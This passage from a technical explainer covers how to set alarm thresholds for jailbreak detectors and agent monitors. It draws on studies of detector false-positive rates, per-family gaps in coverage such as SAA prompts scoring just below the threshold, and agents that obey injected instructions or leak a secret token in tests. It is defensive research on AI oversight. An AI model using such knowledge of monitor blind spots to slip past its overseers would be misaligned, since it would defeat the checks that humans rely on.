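Using the prompts as well as their scores doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs determine a classifier's accuracy on new data only if some assumption about the shift fixes how labels depend on inputs, so no method works for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the distribution of scores within a single class. A guardrail's FPR is determined by that distribution for the benign class.

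One response is to choose among the possible worlds by convention. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) explains that prevalence is ambiguous because part of the benign group may look just like the harmful group. The usual convention is to choose the split that makes the two groups as different as possible. This gives a definite answer, but it counts benign prompts as harmful if they resemble harmful ones, as the safe questions in XSTest do.

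For a model update, the operator has a better option, which is to rescore stored prompts under the new model. Their old labels remain valid because the update doesn't change the prompts. A prompt about killing a Python process, for example, is still harmless. In world A, about 18 of the 1,000 stored benign prompts would reach the old threshold, and in world B the number would stay at 10. As with Cisco's benign set, however, the operator can't use the stored prompts to detect a change in how ordinary users write.

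## Jailbreak detectors: from curated prompts to real users

Rescoring stored benign prompts can correct a threshold after a model update, but only if those prompts resemble what users send. Researchers often set thresholds on curated prompts, which are clean and publicly available. These thresholds can be wrong at deployment, before anyone has changed the monitor or the language model.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors read the language model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's internal states with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the changes to the model's weights that the prompt would call for in training, with those of known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect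 analyses internal states for signs of refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear activation probe. For comparison, the paper also included windowed perplexity, which measures only how improbable the text is.

### A 5% budget on real traffic

For each detector and each of four language models, Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied each threshold to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the false positive rate on ToxicChat.

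| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the budget. Results on WildChat were similar, with 19 of the 20 combinations above 5%. The table isn't a fair ranking of the detectors, because HiddenDetect had to be adapted, as did GradSafe on every model except Llama-2.

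The small calibration set explains part of the error. With 200 prompts, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score, and in 95% of such sets the real FPR lies between about 2.4% and 8.4%. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely produce a measured rate above about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table exceed that. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was still lower than with Dolly, so the kind of prompt matters more than the number of prompts.

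MTK and the linear probe went over the budget partly because Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 benign examples they rely on. The calibration set excludes exact duplicates, but other Dolly prompts still score unusually low on a detector built partly from Dolly, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity don't use those examples and also went over the budget on every model. Hidden jailbreaks among the "benign" prompts don't explain the overruns, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

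The error can be much larger. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to whole conversations on Llama 3.1. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of 183 synthetic benign conversations flagged 90.9% of 2,000 from WildChat. Their detector scored overlapping parts of each conversation and kept the highest score, so longer conversations had more chances to raise an alarm. Most of the synthetic ones were two turns long. But when they scored each conversation once, as a single text, the false positive rate still rose from 15.3% to 90.7%. The synthetic conversations covered topics such as cooking and travel, and had none of the emotionally intense exchanges, attack-like wording or requests near the limits of content policies found in real traffic.

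### What recalibration costs

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts and tested them on another 500. MTK's FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4% on the four models. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat also transferred to the other dataset better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

The lower FPR came with a lower TPR. MTK's average TPR over twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The table gives the same change for the other three detectors that read model internals.

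| Average TPR, Dolly → ToxicChat threshold | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.4% → 70.5% | 88.0% → 68.3% | 76.5% → 50.6% | 76.5% → 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% → 69.7% | 85.6% → 64.6% | 75.4% → 35.0% | 74.4% → 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% → 48.8% | 13.1% → 8.5% | 3.7% → 9.4% | 77.2% → 52.9% |

Recalibration left every score unchanged, so it didn't make the detectors worse. On curated prompts, MTK on Llama-2 seemed to offer a TPR of 96.5% with an FPR of 5%, but it couldn't achieve both on ToxicChat. There, an operator could choose a TPR of 96.5% with an FPR of 23.6%, or a TPR of 57.0% with an FPR of 5.4%. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the Dolly threshold had been too strict, so recalibration loosened it.

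A 5% FPR is still high for a chatbot, because it means 500 false alarms per 10,000 benign prompts. At a target FPR of 1%, no detector that reads internals had an average TPR above 41.6%. MTK on Llama-3 had an average TPR of only 17.4%, although its average AUROC was 0.962. All of these averages weight each family equally, whether it has 19 prompts or 500, and they measure how well detectors catch attack prompts, not how many harmful answers they prevent.

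### Coverage by attack family

The averages hide families that a detector misses almost completely. These are MTK's results for three families of 500 prompts each, with thresholds set on ToxicChat for a 5% FPR.

| AUROC, TPR | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
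| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |

On Llama-2, SAA has a higher AUROC than PAIR but a far lower TPR. The SAA prompts have very similar scores, which are higher than about 94% of benign scores but mostly just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raises the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. This adds 443 detections and 11 false alarms, which rise from 27 to 38 on the 500 benign test prompts.

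This also makes the TPR depend on which calibration prompts happen to be sampled. Even with 1,000 prompts, the FPR at a 5% target has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so another sample could give a very different TPR for SAA on Llama-2. The miss on Llama-3 is more stable. An operator can find such gaps by testing each family separately at the threshold they will use, but this doesn't measure how well the detector catches jailbreaks that nobody has collected.

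### Reference data and calibration data

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish the data inside a detector, which they call reference data (R), from the data used to set its threshold, which they call calibration data (C). A prompt x gets the score s(x; R), and the threshold is the score that a chosen share of C exceeds. The reference sets behind conformal p-values and Cisco's scale are calibration data in this sense. Changing C affects only the threshold, whereas changing R changes the scores, possibly their order, and therefore also the threshold that the same C produces.

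MTK shows how the order can change. Its reference data are 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the k nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

Here m₁ is the number of malicious prompts closer than the nearest benign one, m₂ the number closer than the second-nearest benign one, and so on. Suppose k = 3 and the list begins benign, benign, malicious, benign. The benign prompts are in positions 1, 2 and 4, so r = 2 + 1/3 = 2.33. If an engineer replaces a distant malicious prompt with one closer than all of these, r rises to 3.33. For a new prompt elsewhere in the space, r may stay the same. MTK then scores how unusual the values of r are across the layers, so the replacement can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious.

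To test the effect, the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts on each model with either ordinary prompts from the same source or prompts resembling SAA. None of the new prompts were in the test set. They reset the threshold to give a 5% FPR each time and averaged the results over three sets of reference data.

| TPR for SAA, average TPR for the other 11 families | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
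|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replacements | 0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| Replacements resembling SAA | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change took the detector from missing almost all SAA prompts to catching all of them, while detection of the other families fell modestly. On Mistral, it didn't help with SAA and ruined detection of every other family. The threshold had the same target FPR throughout, so an operator watching only the FPR wouldn't have noticed any of these effects.

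Random choices also affect the results. When the authors redrew the reference data for Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. Among about 50 random seeds, those in MTK's public release ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. The authors don't speculate about why, but a typical user who builds new reference data should expect somewhat worse results.

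New reference data amount to a new version of the monitor, so the operator has to rescore the calibration prompts and retest each attack family.

### An average of unequal groups

Calibrating on real users fixes the FPR only for their overall mix. Suppose 90% of a service's benign prompts have an FPR of 0.5%, and the other 10%, which come from programmers, have an FPR of 5.5%. The overall rate is

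0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 5.5% = 1.0%

which is exactly on a 1% target. Of 10,000 benign prompts, the monitor flags 45 of the 9,000 from other users and 55 of the 1,000 from programmers. Programmers send a tenth of the prompts and get more than half of the false alarms.

If both groups' benign scores follow normal curves with the same spread, this happens when programmers score only about one standard deviation higher on average. A stricter threshold makes the inequality worse. At an overall FPR of 0.1%, programmers' rate would be about 23 times that of other users, compared with 11 times at 1%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds this pattern in census data with a simulated screening system. The system raises an alert when a person matches enough attributes. With three matches required, the false-alert rate in the most exposed group was 4 times that in the least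 exposed. With seven, it was 107 times as high.

An operator can find such differences by calculating, for each source of traffic, the threshold that would give the target FPR. If these thresholds are far apart, one shared threshold can't give every source the same FPR. *Gate AI* (2026) uses this check for an AI security product.

Equal FPRs aren't necessarily the right goal, because they can make precision unequal. The definitions of the rates imply that in any group

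FPR = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), 50% of group A and 30% of group B are positive cases. A shared threshold gives the groups similar precision (73.1% and 68.5%) but different FPRs (26.7% and 9.3%). Lowering group B's threshold raises its FPR to 26.9%, about the same as group A's. By the formula, group B's precision then falls to about 54%, so an alarm there is much less likely to be correct than one in group A. Choosing between equal precision and equal FPRs resembles the choice between a fixed probability and a fixed share in fraud scoring.

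### A separate map for each group

An operator who wants equal FPRs can build a separate quantile map for each group from its benign scores, much as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) adjusts predictions by their rank within each group. With F_g as the CDF of group g's benign scores and G as the shared target, the map is

s → G⁻¹(F_g(s))

Each map preserves the order of scores within its group, but using separate maps can reverse the order of scores from different groups. Suppose a raw score of 0.60 has a rank of 0.995 among other users' benign scores, while 0.70 has a rank of 0.95 among programmers'. The maps then place the other user's prompt above the programmer's, although its raw score is lower. This is an improvement if the other user's prompt is harmful and the programmer's is not, but a new mistake if the programmer's is the harmful one. Unlike a single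 map, separate maps can therefore raise or lower AUROC. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains this effect for risk scores in medicine and other fields.

The effect on detection depends on the programmers' harmful prompts. In the table, all scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the shared threshold catches half of other users' harmful prompts. Both options give 100 false alarms per 10,000 benign prompts.

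| Other users, programmers | Shared threshold | Separate maps |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.5%, 5.5% | 1%, 1% |
| TPR, if programmers' harmful prompts also score higher | 50%, 84% | 60%, 60% |
| TPR, if only their benign prompts score higher | 50%, 50% | 60%, 23% |

If programmers' scores are all higher by the same amount, separate maps remove the difference. If only their benign prompts score higher, separate maps make the FPR fairer but miss most of the harmful prompts in that group. The overall TPR still rises from 50% to 56% when programmers send a tenth of all harmful prompts, but it falls to 42% when they send half. Anyone who can pass for a programmer is also treated more leniently.

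A partial map limits the reordering. Liu and colleagues map only a chosen share of one group's highest scores. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) instead matches groups only at selected quantiles. An operator with one alarm threshold needs to match groups only at that threshold, since the rest of the scale doesn't affect who gets flagged.

Separate maps need far more data. With 200 benign prompts from a group and a 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the real FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. By Feedzai's rule, keeping the error within 10% at a 1% FPR takes about 38,000 benign events per group. An operator who samples ordinary traffic would have to go through about 380,000 benign prompts to collect that many from programmers. Requiring a guarantee for every group when samples are small can make a system nearly useless.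 *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test with about 200 calibration examples per group, a rule that had to be safe for all groups cut the share of cases the classifier could answer from 62% to 2%.

### Conditional quantile transport

Groups are a crude way to describe differences between prompts, and many relevant features, such as length, vary continuously. Sheta and colleagues, for instance, recommend thresholds that depend on conversation length. A conditional quantile map replaces F_g(s) with F(s | z), the rank of a score among benign prompts with similar features z. A model can learn these ranks from all prompts together, so it doesn't need a large sample for every length.

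*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. An example's score is higher the more it looks like part of the training set. To interpret a score, an auditor needs the scores of comparable examples that were not in the training set, but often has only examples from a different population. Like curated benign prompts, these examples show what scores are normal, but for the wrong population.

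The method first fits curves q_τ(z) that give the score at each rank τ for examples with features z. To fit the curve for τ = 0.99, it penalises a prediction that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. It then finds the rank of each available non-member among similar examples, draws features z′ from the target population, and records q_τ(z′), the score at the same rank. For a jailbreak detector, a short, benign curated prompt with a score of 0.40 might have a rank of 0.98 among short prompts. If the score at that rank is 0.65 for long prompts, the method records 0.65 whenever it draws the features of a long prompt. Many draws give an estimate of the scores that benign prompts from real users would get.

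An operator could use that estimate to set a single threshold, without changing the order of any prompts. Suppose programming prompts make up 10% of the curated set and 50% of benign real traffic. With the FPRs from the earlier example, the change in mix alone raises the overall rate from 1% to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%, so the threshold has to go up. Weighting the curated prompts to match the mix in real traffic would also correct the threshold. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves, for prediction intervals, that weighting keeps the average error rate valid if the change in the mix is known. Using F(s | z) itself as the score aims for the same FPR on every kind of prompt, not just the right overall rate, and reorders prompts as group maps do.

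Both uses assume that benign prompts with the same features have the same distribution of scores in both populations. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable without labels. The assumption fails if real programmers write differently from the people who wrote the curated programming prompts in ways that z doesn't capture. The curated set also has to contain every kind of prompt that real users send, since otherwise the model has to extrapolate. Dolly probably lacks prompts like many of those in ToxicChat. For monitors, another problem is that features drawn from unlabelled traffic include those of harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues avoid this by taking the target features from known members of the training set.

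They also estimate the method's error. Within the available non-members, they fit the curves on the examples least like the target population, predict the scores of those most like it, and compare these with the actual scores. They repeat this with different distances between the two groups to estimate the error at the real distance, which they subtract from the result. In one test, the auditor measured a leakage of 0.76 with the right comparison examples and 1.51 with heavily brightened images. The corrected method gave 0.42, which understates the leakage considerably. For a model trained on scientific papers from 2023, with papers from 2026 as the comparison, it gave 1.39, close to the correct 1.49. They acknowledge that their guarantee rests on assumptions that an auditor can't realistically check.

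If the conditional ranks are right, they should be spread evenly across the target population's normal examples, with 1% above 0.99 and 5% above 0.95. On several data sets, Yang and colleagues found that true non-members from the target population ranked too high, so the uncorrected transport had adjusted too little. For a jailbreak detector, that would mean more false alarms than planned. Checking that the ranks are evenly spread requires real prompts that someone has confirmed as benign. An operator with 1,000 of these could set an overall threshold directly, but fewer are enough to expose a large error. Out of 300 benign prompts, a threshold with a 5% FPR should flag about 15, while MTK's Dolly threshold on Llama-2 would flag about 71.

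## Agent monitors: alarms per step and alarms per task

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and a monitor can score each step. An operator could map these scores so that exactly 1% of benign steps reach the threshold under every version. Whether this is enough depends on what an alarm does. If it sends one step to a reviewer, the rate per step determines the reviewer's workload. If it stops the agent, users care about how many of their tasks it interrupts, which also depends on how many steps a task takes.

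### From steps to tasks

Suppose each benign step raises an alarm with probability p, independently of the others. A task of n steps finishes without an alarm only if all n scores stay below the threshold, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The FPR per task, meaning the share of benign tasks with at least one alarm, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose an update makes the agent more thorough, so it takes 20 steps instead of 5, while the FPR per step stays at 1%.

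| | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FPR per step | 1% | 1% |
| Alarms per 1,000 benign tasks | 50 | 200 |
| FPR per task, independent steps | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| FPR per task, lowest possible | 1% | 1% |
| FPR per task, highest possible | 5% | 20% |

The last two rows don't assume independence. Gao shows that the FPR per task is between p and the smaller of np and 1. It equals p if every task with an alarm has one at every step, as when 1% of tasks raise an alarm at every step and the rest raise none, and np if no task has more than one alarm. For 20-step tasks that leaves a 20-fold range, and more data on single steps won't narrow it unless the data show which steps belong to the same task.

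Real alarms fall between these extremes. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one AI agent press another to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A probe read the second agent's internal states before each call to the language model, and its threshold flagged 5% of benign calls. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one, but 59% did. Raghav attributes the difference to alarms clustering in the same episodes. Differences in episode length may also contribute, because a mix of short and long episodes has a lower average alarm rate than the formula gives for their average length.

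Longer runs can also raise the alarm rate per step. An agent's input usually grows as it works because it includes the earlier steps. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe using a weighted average over the tokens raised too many alarms on long inputs. A threshold set on the first 5 steps of a task may therefore flag more than 1% of benign steps by step 20.

### The highest score in each task

A task raises at least one alarm if and only if its highest step score reaches the threshold. The operator can run 1,000 benign tasks, record the highest score from each, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of these maxima. About 1% of benign tasks will then raise an alarm, even if scores within a task are correlated, because the maxima already reflect that correlation. The monitor can still raise an alarm immediately, because it compares each new step's score with the threshold. Rank scores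 and quantile maps can be built the same way, using the highest score from each task instead of the score of each event.

*ConfGuard* (2026) found a similar benefit for a monitor of maintenance-planning agents. In simulations of machines that ran until they failed, calibrating on single windows of data produced an average false-abstention rate of 9.8%, against a target of 5%. On two sets of engine data, calibrating on whole trajectories kept every monitor within its target.

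A threshold set per task has to be much stricter than one set per step. With 20 independent steps, an FPR of 1% per task requires about 0.05% per step. In Raghav's test, the threshold that flagged 5% of benign calls caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. A stricter threshold that interrupted about 5% of episodes without a leak caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes. Raghav chose this stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold set on the probe's training episodes interrupted 29% of the test episodes without a leak. The calibration tasks therefore have to be ones the monitor was not trained on, as with anomaly detectors.

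Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a single threshold for whole outputs. A separate verifier model scores the output after every token, reasoning step or reply, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score passes the threshold. Their scores measure safety, so a low score is the suspicious one, but the method is the same with the scale turned round. They take n safe outputs and choose the most sensitive threshold for which

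(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of safe outputs with an alarm at any step and ε is the tolerated share. This is the conformal p-value rule applied to the most suspicious score in each output, so if calibration and later outputs are exchangeable, at most a share ε of safe outputs will raise an alarm on average.

In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, this rule kept false alarms within the budget for step-by-step solutions to maths problems and for conversations with harmful requests. Detection depended on the verifier. A detector trained for the purpose caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in another. On the maths problems, they also replaced the verifier with the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words, which took very little extra computation to obtain. With a false-alarm budget of about 30%, this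 caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% for the verifier.

They compared their threshold with e-valuator, a method that trains a separate estimator for every step. E-valuator caught more wrong or harmful outputs in some tests, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a wrong maths solution. An operator can instead calibrate the threshold on unsafe outputs. This keeps the TPR above a chosen level while the FPR varies, but it needs labelled examples of the outputs the monitor should catch.

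### How many benign tasks a guarantee needs

Schirmer and colleagues' basic rule can set a threshold for a 5% budget with only 19 safe outputs, since (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) is 5%. The threshold is then the most suspicious score among them. As with other conformal p-values, the guarantee covers only the average FPR across calibration sets, and the FPR would be above 5% for 38% of sets this size. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the FPR within the budget for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Gao uses an exact calculation based on order statistics, which are the scores sorted by size.

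Let c be the score that exactly 5% of benign tasks exceed at some step. Suppose the operator calibrates on m independent benign tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. The FPR per task is above 5% only if this threshold is below c, and that happens only if all m maxima are below c. Each maximum is below c with probability 0.95, so the chance of failure is 0.95^m. Keeping it at or below 5% requires

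0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 benign tasks. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that, with fewer, choosing another observed score as the threshold wouldn't help, because all the others are lower and would raise even more false alarms. The minimum grows quickly for tighter budgets.

| Budget for the FPR per task | Benign tasks needed for 95% confidence |
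|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These have to be separate tasks. Sixty steps from three tasks count as three, because steps in the same task tend to have similar scores.

With more than the minimum number of benign tasks, the operator can use a lower score as the threshold. A threshold at the r-th highest maximum exceeds the budget when fewer than r of the m maxima are above c, and the binomial distribution gives the probability. With 100 benign tasks and a 5% budget, the fifth-highest maximum matches the budget on the sample, but its real FPR is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) also reports a simulation in which matching the budget on the sample did not reliably keep the real rate within it. The second-highest maximum exceeds the budget for only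 3.7% of calibration sets, so Gao's rule selects it. Its FPR averages about 2%, well below the budget, so the monitor misses some harmful tasks that a threshold with an FPR of 5% would have caught.

### Ties at the top of the scale

The calculation needs more care when many tasks have the same score. Suppose a language model grades each step from 1 to 10, and a task's score is its highest grade. If 1% of benign tasks score 10 and another 8% score 9, the highest score among 59 benign tasks is 9 about 55% of the time and 10 in nearly all other cases. When it is 9, an operator who raises an alarm at 9 or above gets an FPR of 9%, which exceeds the 5% budget.

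Gao solves this by raising an alarm only for scores strictly above the selected one, which here means only for a 10. The FPR is then 1%, and the guarantee holds because tied scores can only reduce the number of alarms. But if even one of the 59 tasks has a 10, no score is high enough to raise an alarm.

Longer runs make this worse. Suppose 0.4% of benign steps get a 10, independently of each other. With 5 steps per task, 2.0% of benign tasks have at least one 10. With 20 steps, 7.7% do, so the only way to stay within a 5% budget is to raise no alarms. Only finer scores would help, as with the tied card payments in Berlin's test.

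### Gao's audit in four settings

Gao applied the certified thresholds to four settings, with budgets of 5% and 10%. In each setting, he compared a monitor that used only visible information, such as the text, with one that read a language model's internal states and one that combined the two. The table gives the results for the combined monitor.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Unit | AUROC | FPR, TPR at 5% budget | FPR, TPR at 10% budget |
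|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A high-stakes input | One input | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| LASR | A refusal by the model | One request | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | An agent obeying an injected instruction | Ten attempts at one case | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A browser agent failing its task | One task template | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

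At the 5% budget, adding the internal states raised the TPR from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Both monitors still fell short of Gao's 80% minimum. In a later experiment on LASR, Gao trained a monitor for low false-positive rates, having already seen the test results. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with fewer false alarms. However, when he trained a version for the 5% budget, the TPR fell from 72% to 57%.

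AgentDojo tests agents that use tools. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads tool output containing an attacker's hidden instruction, and the monitor scores the agent's next request to the model before the agent acts. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and a detection if it flagged any unsafe attempt. A case with both kinds of attempt counts towards both rates.

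One monitor averaged the internal states over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. It also raised no false alarms in the 75 cases with a safe attempt, so its threshold was stricter on the test cases than the budget required. At the 10% budget it detected four of the 38, again with no false alarms.

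The other three monitors had the opposite problem, with FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0% at thresholds set for a 10% budget. Each threshold was the fifth-highest maximum among 100 calibration cases, which should give an FPR of about 5% on average. Gao calculates that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 would have been 0.17%. The agent, the monitors and the thresholds were the same in both sets, so a different selection of tasks was apparently enough to break the guarantee.

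On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had 23 independent benign templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. Even a threshold at the highest score would have exceeded that budget for 8.9% of calibration sets. Gao's calibration rule therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not report this as an FPR of zero because the absence of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works.

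The AgentDojo test had only 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a real detection rate of up to about 9%. The test also covers only one language model and one kind of attack.

Counting ten attempts as one unit also limits the results. Gao describes it as a stress test for systems that may retry a task. It doesn't estimate the error rates of an agent that runs once, or of a system that stops at the first alarm and so prevents later attempts. When Gao took one attempt per case and recalibrated the monitor that used only visible information, its TPR at the 5% budget was 36%, compared with 5% for ten attempts. But that result depends heavily on which attempt is used. Only four of the ten attempts had enough calibration cases for a 5% threshold, and their TPRs ranged from 5% to 36%.

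### After an update to the agent

A threshold set on the highest score per task also stops working if an update lengthens the runs. With 5 independent steps, an FPR of 1% per task corresponds to about 0.2% per step. If the new agent takes 20 steps and its benign steps score as before, the same threshold gives

1 − 0.99^4 = 3.9%

per task, because each new task is equivalent to four old ones.

When the agent changes, rescoring stored data can't correct this as it can for a guardrail probe, because the stored transcripts record the old agent's actions. To reset the threshold, the operator has to run benign tasks again with the new agent and check that it did nothing harmful in them. A 1% budget requires 299 tasks, which is a considerable expense for every release. If only the monitor changes, the operator can rescore the old transcripts.

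*CURA* (2026) describes a monitor from Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The monitor is meant to predict which tasks will fail, not to detect harmful ones. It keeps a running total of signals such as the number of tokens the agent writes, phrases like "not working" and unexpected changes on the screen, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In repeated tests on tasks that weren't used to set the threshold, with a budget of 10%, it interrupted 5.6% of successful tasks on average and detected 41% of failures.

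When a stronger language model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. Kumar and colleagues conclude that an operator has to recalibrate the threshold on successful runs of the new system. The size of the increase is less certain, because the only full set of runs they describe with the new planner covers tasks that the original agent had failed. The new planner succeeded on 23 of these. If the new false-alarm rate comes from those runs, it reflects a few unusually difficult tasks, and their difficulty may explain part of the increase.

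Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, since an update can make new outputs differ from the calibration outputs, and their tests don't cover this case. They also acknowledge that a single threshold doesn't account for scores that tend to rise or fall as an output gets longer.

An operator who can limit the number of steps can instead set the FPR per step from that limit. The FPR per task is never more than np, so holding the FPR at every step to 0.05% keeps the FPR per task at or below 1% for tasks of up to 20 steps, however the alarms cluster. An update that lengthens runs from 5 steps to 20 then can't break the 1% budget, as long as the operator keeps the rate per step at 0.05%. But while tasks still take 5 steps, at most 0.25% of benign ones raise an alarm, so the monitor misses detections that the budget would have allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, the rate per step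 would have to be 0.01%, which takes far more benign data to measure.
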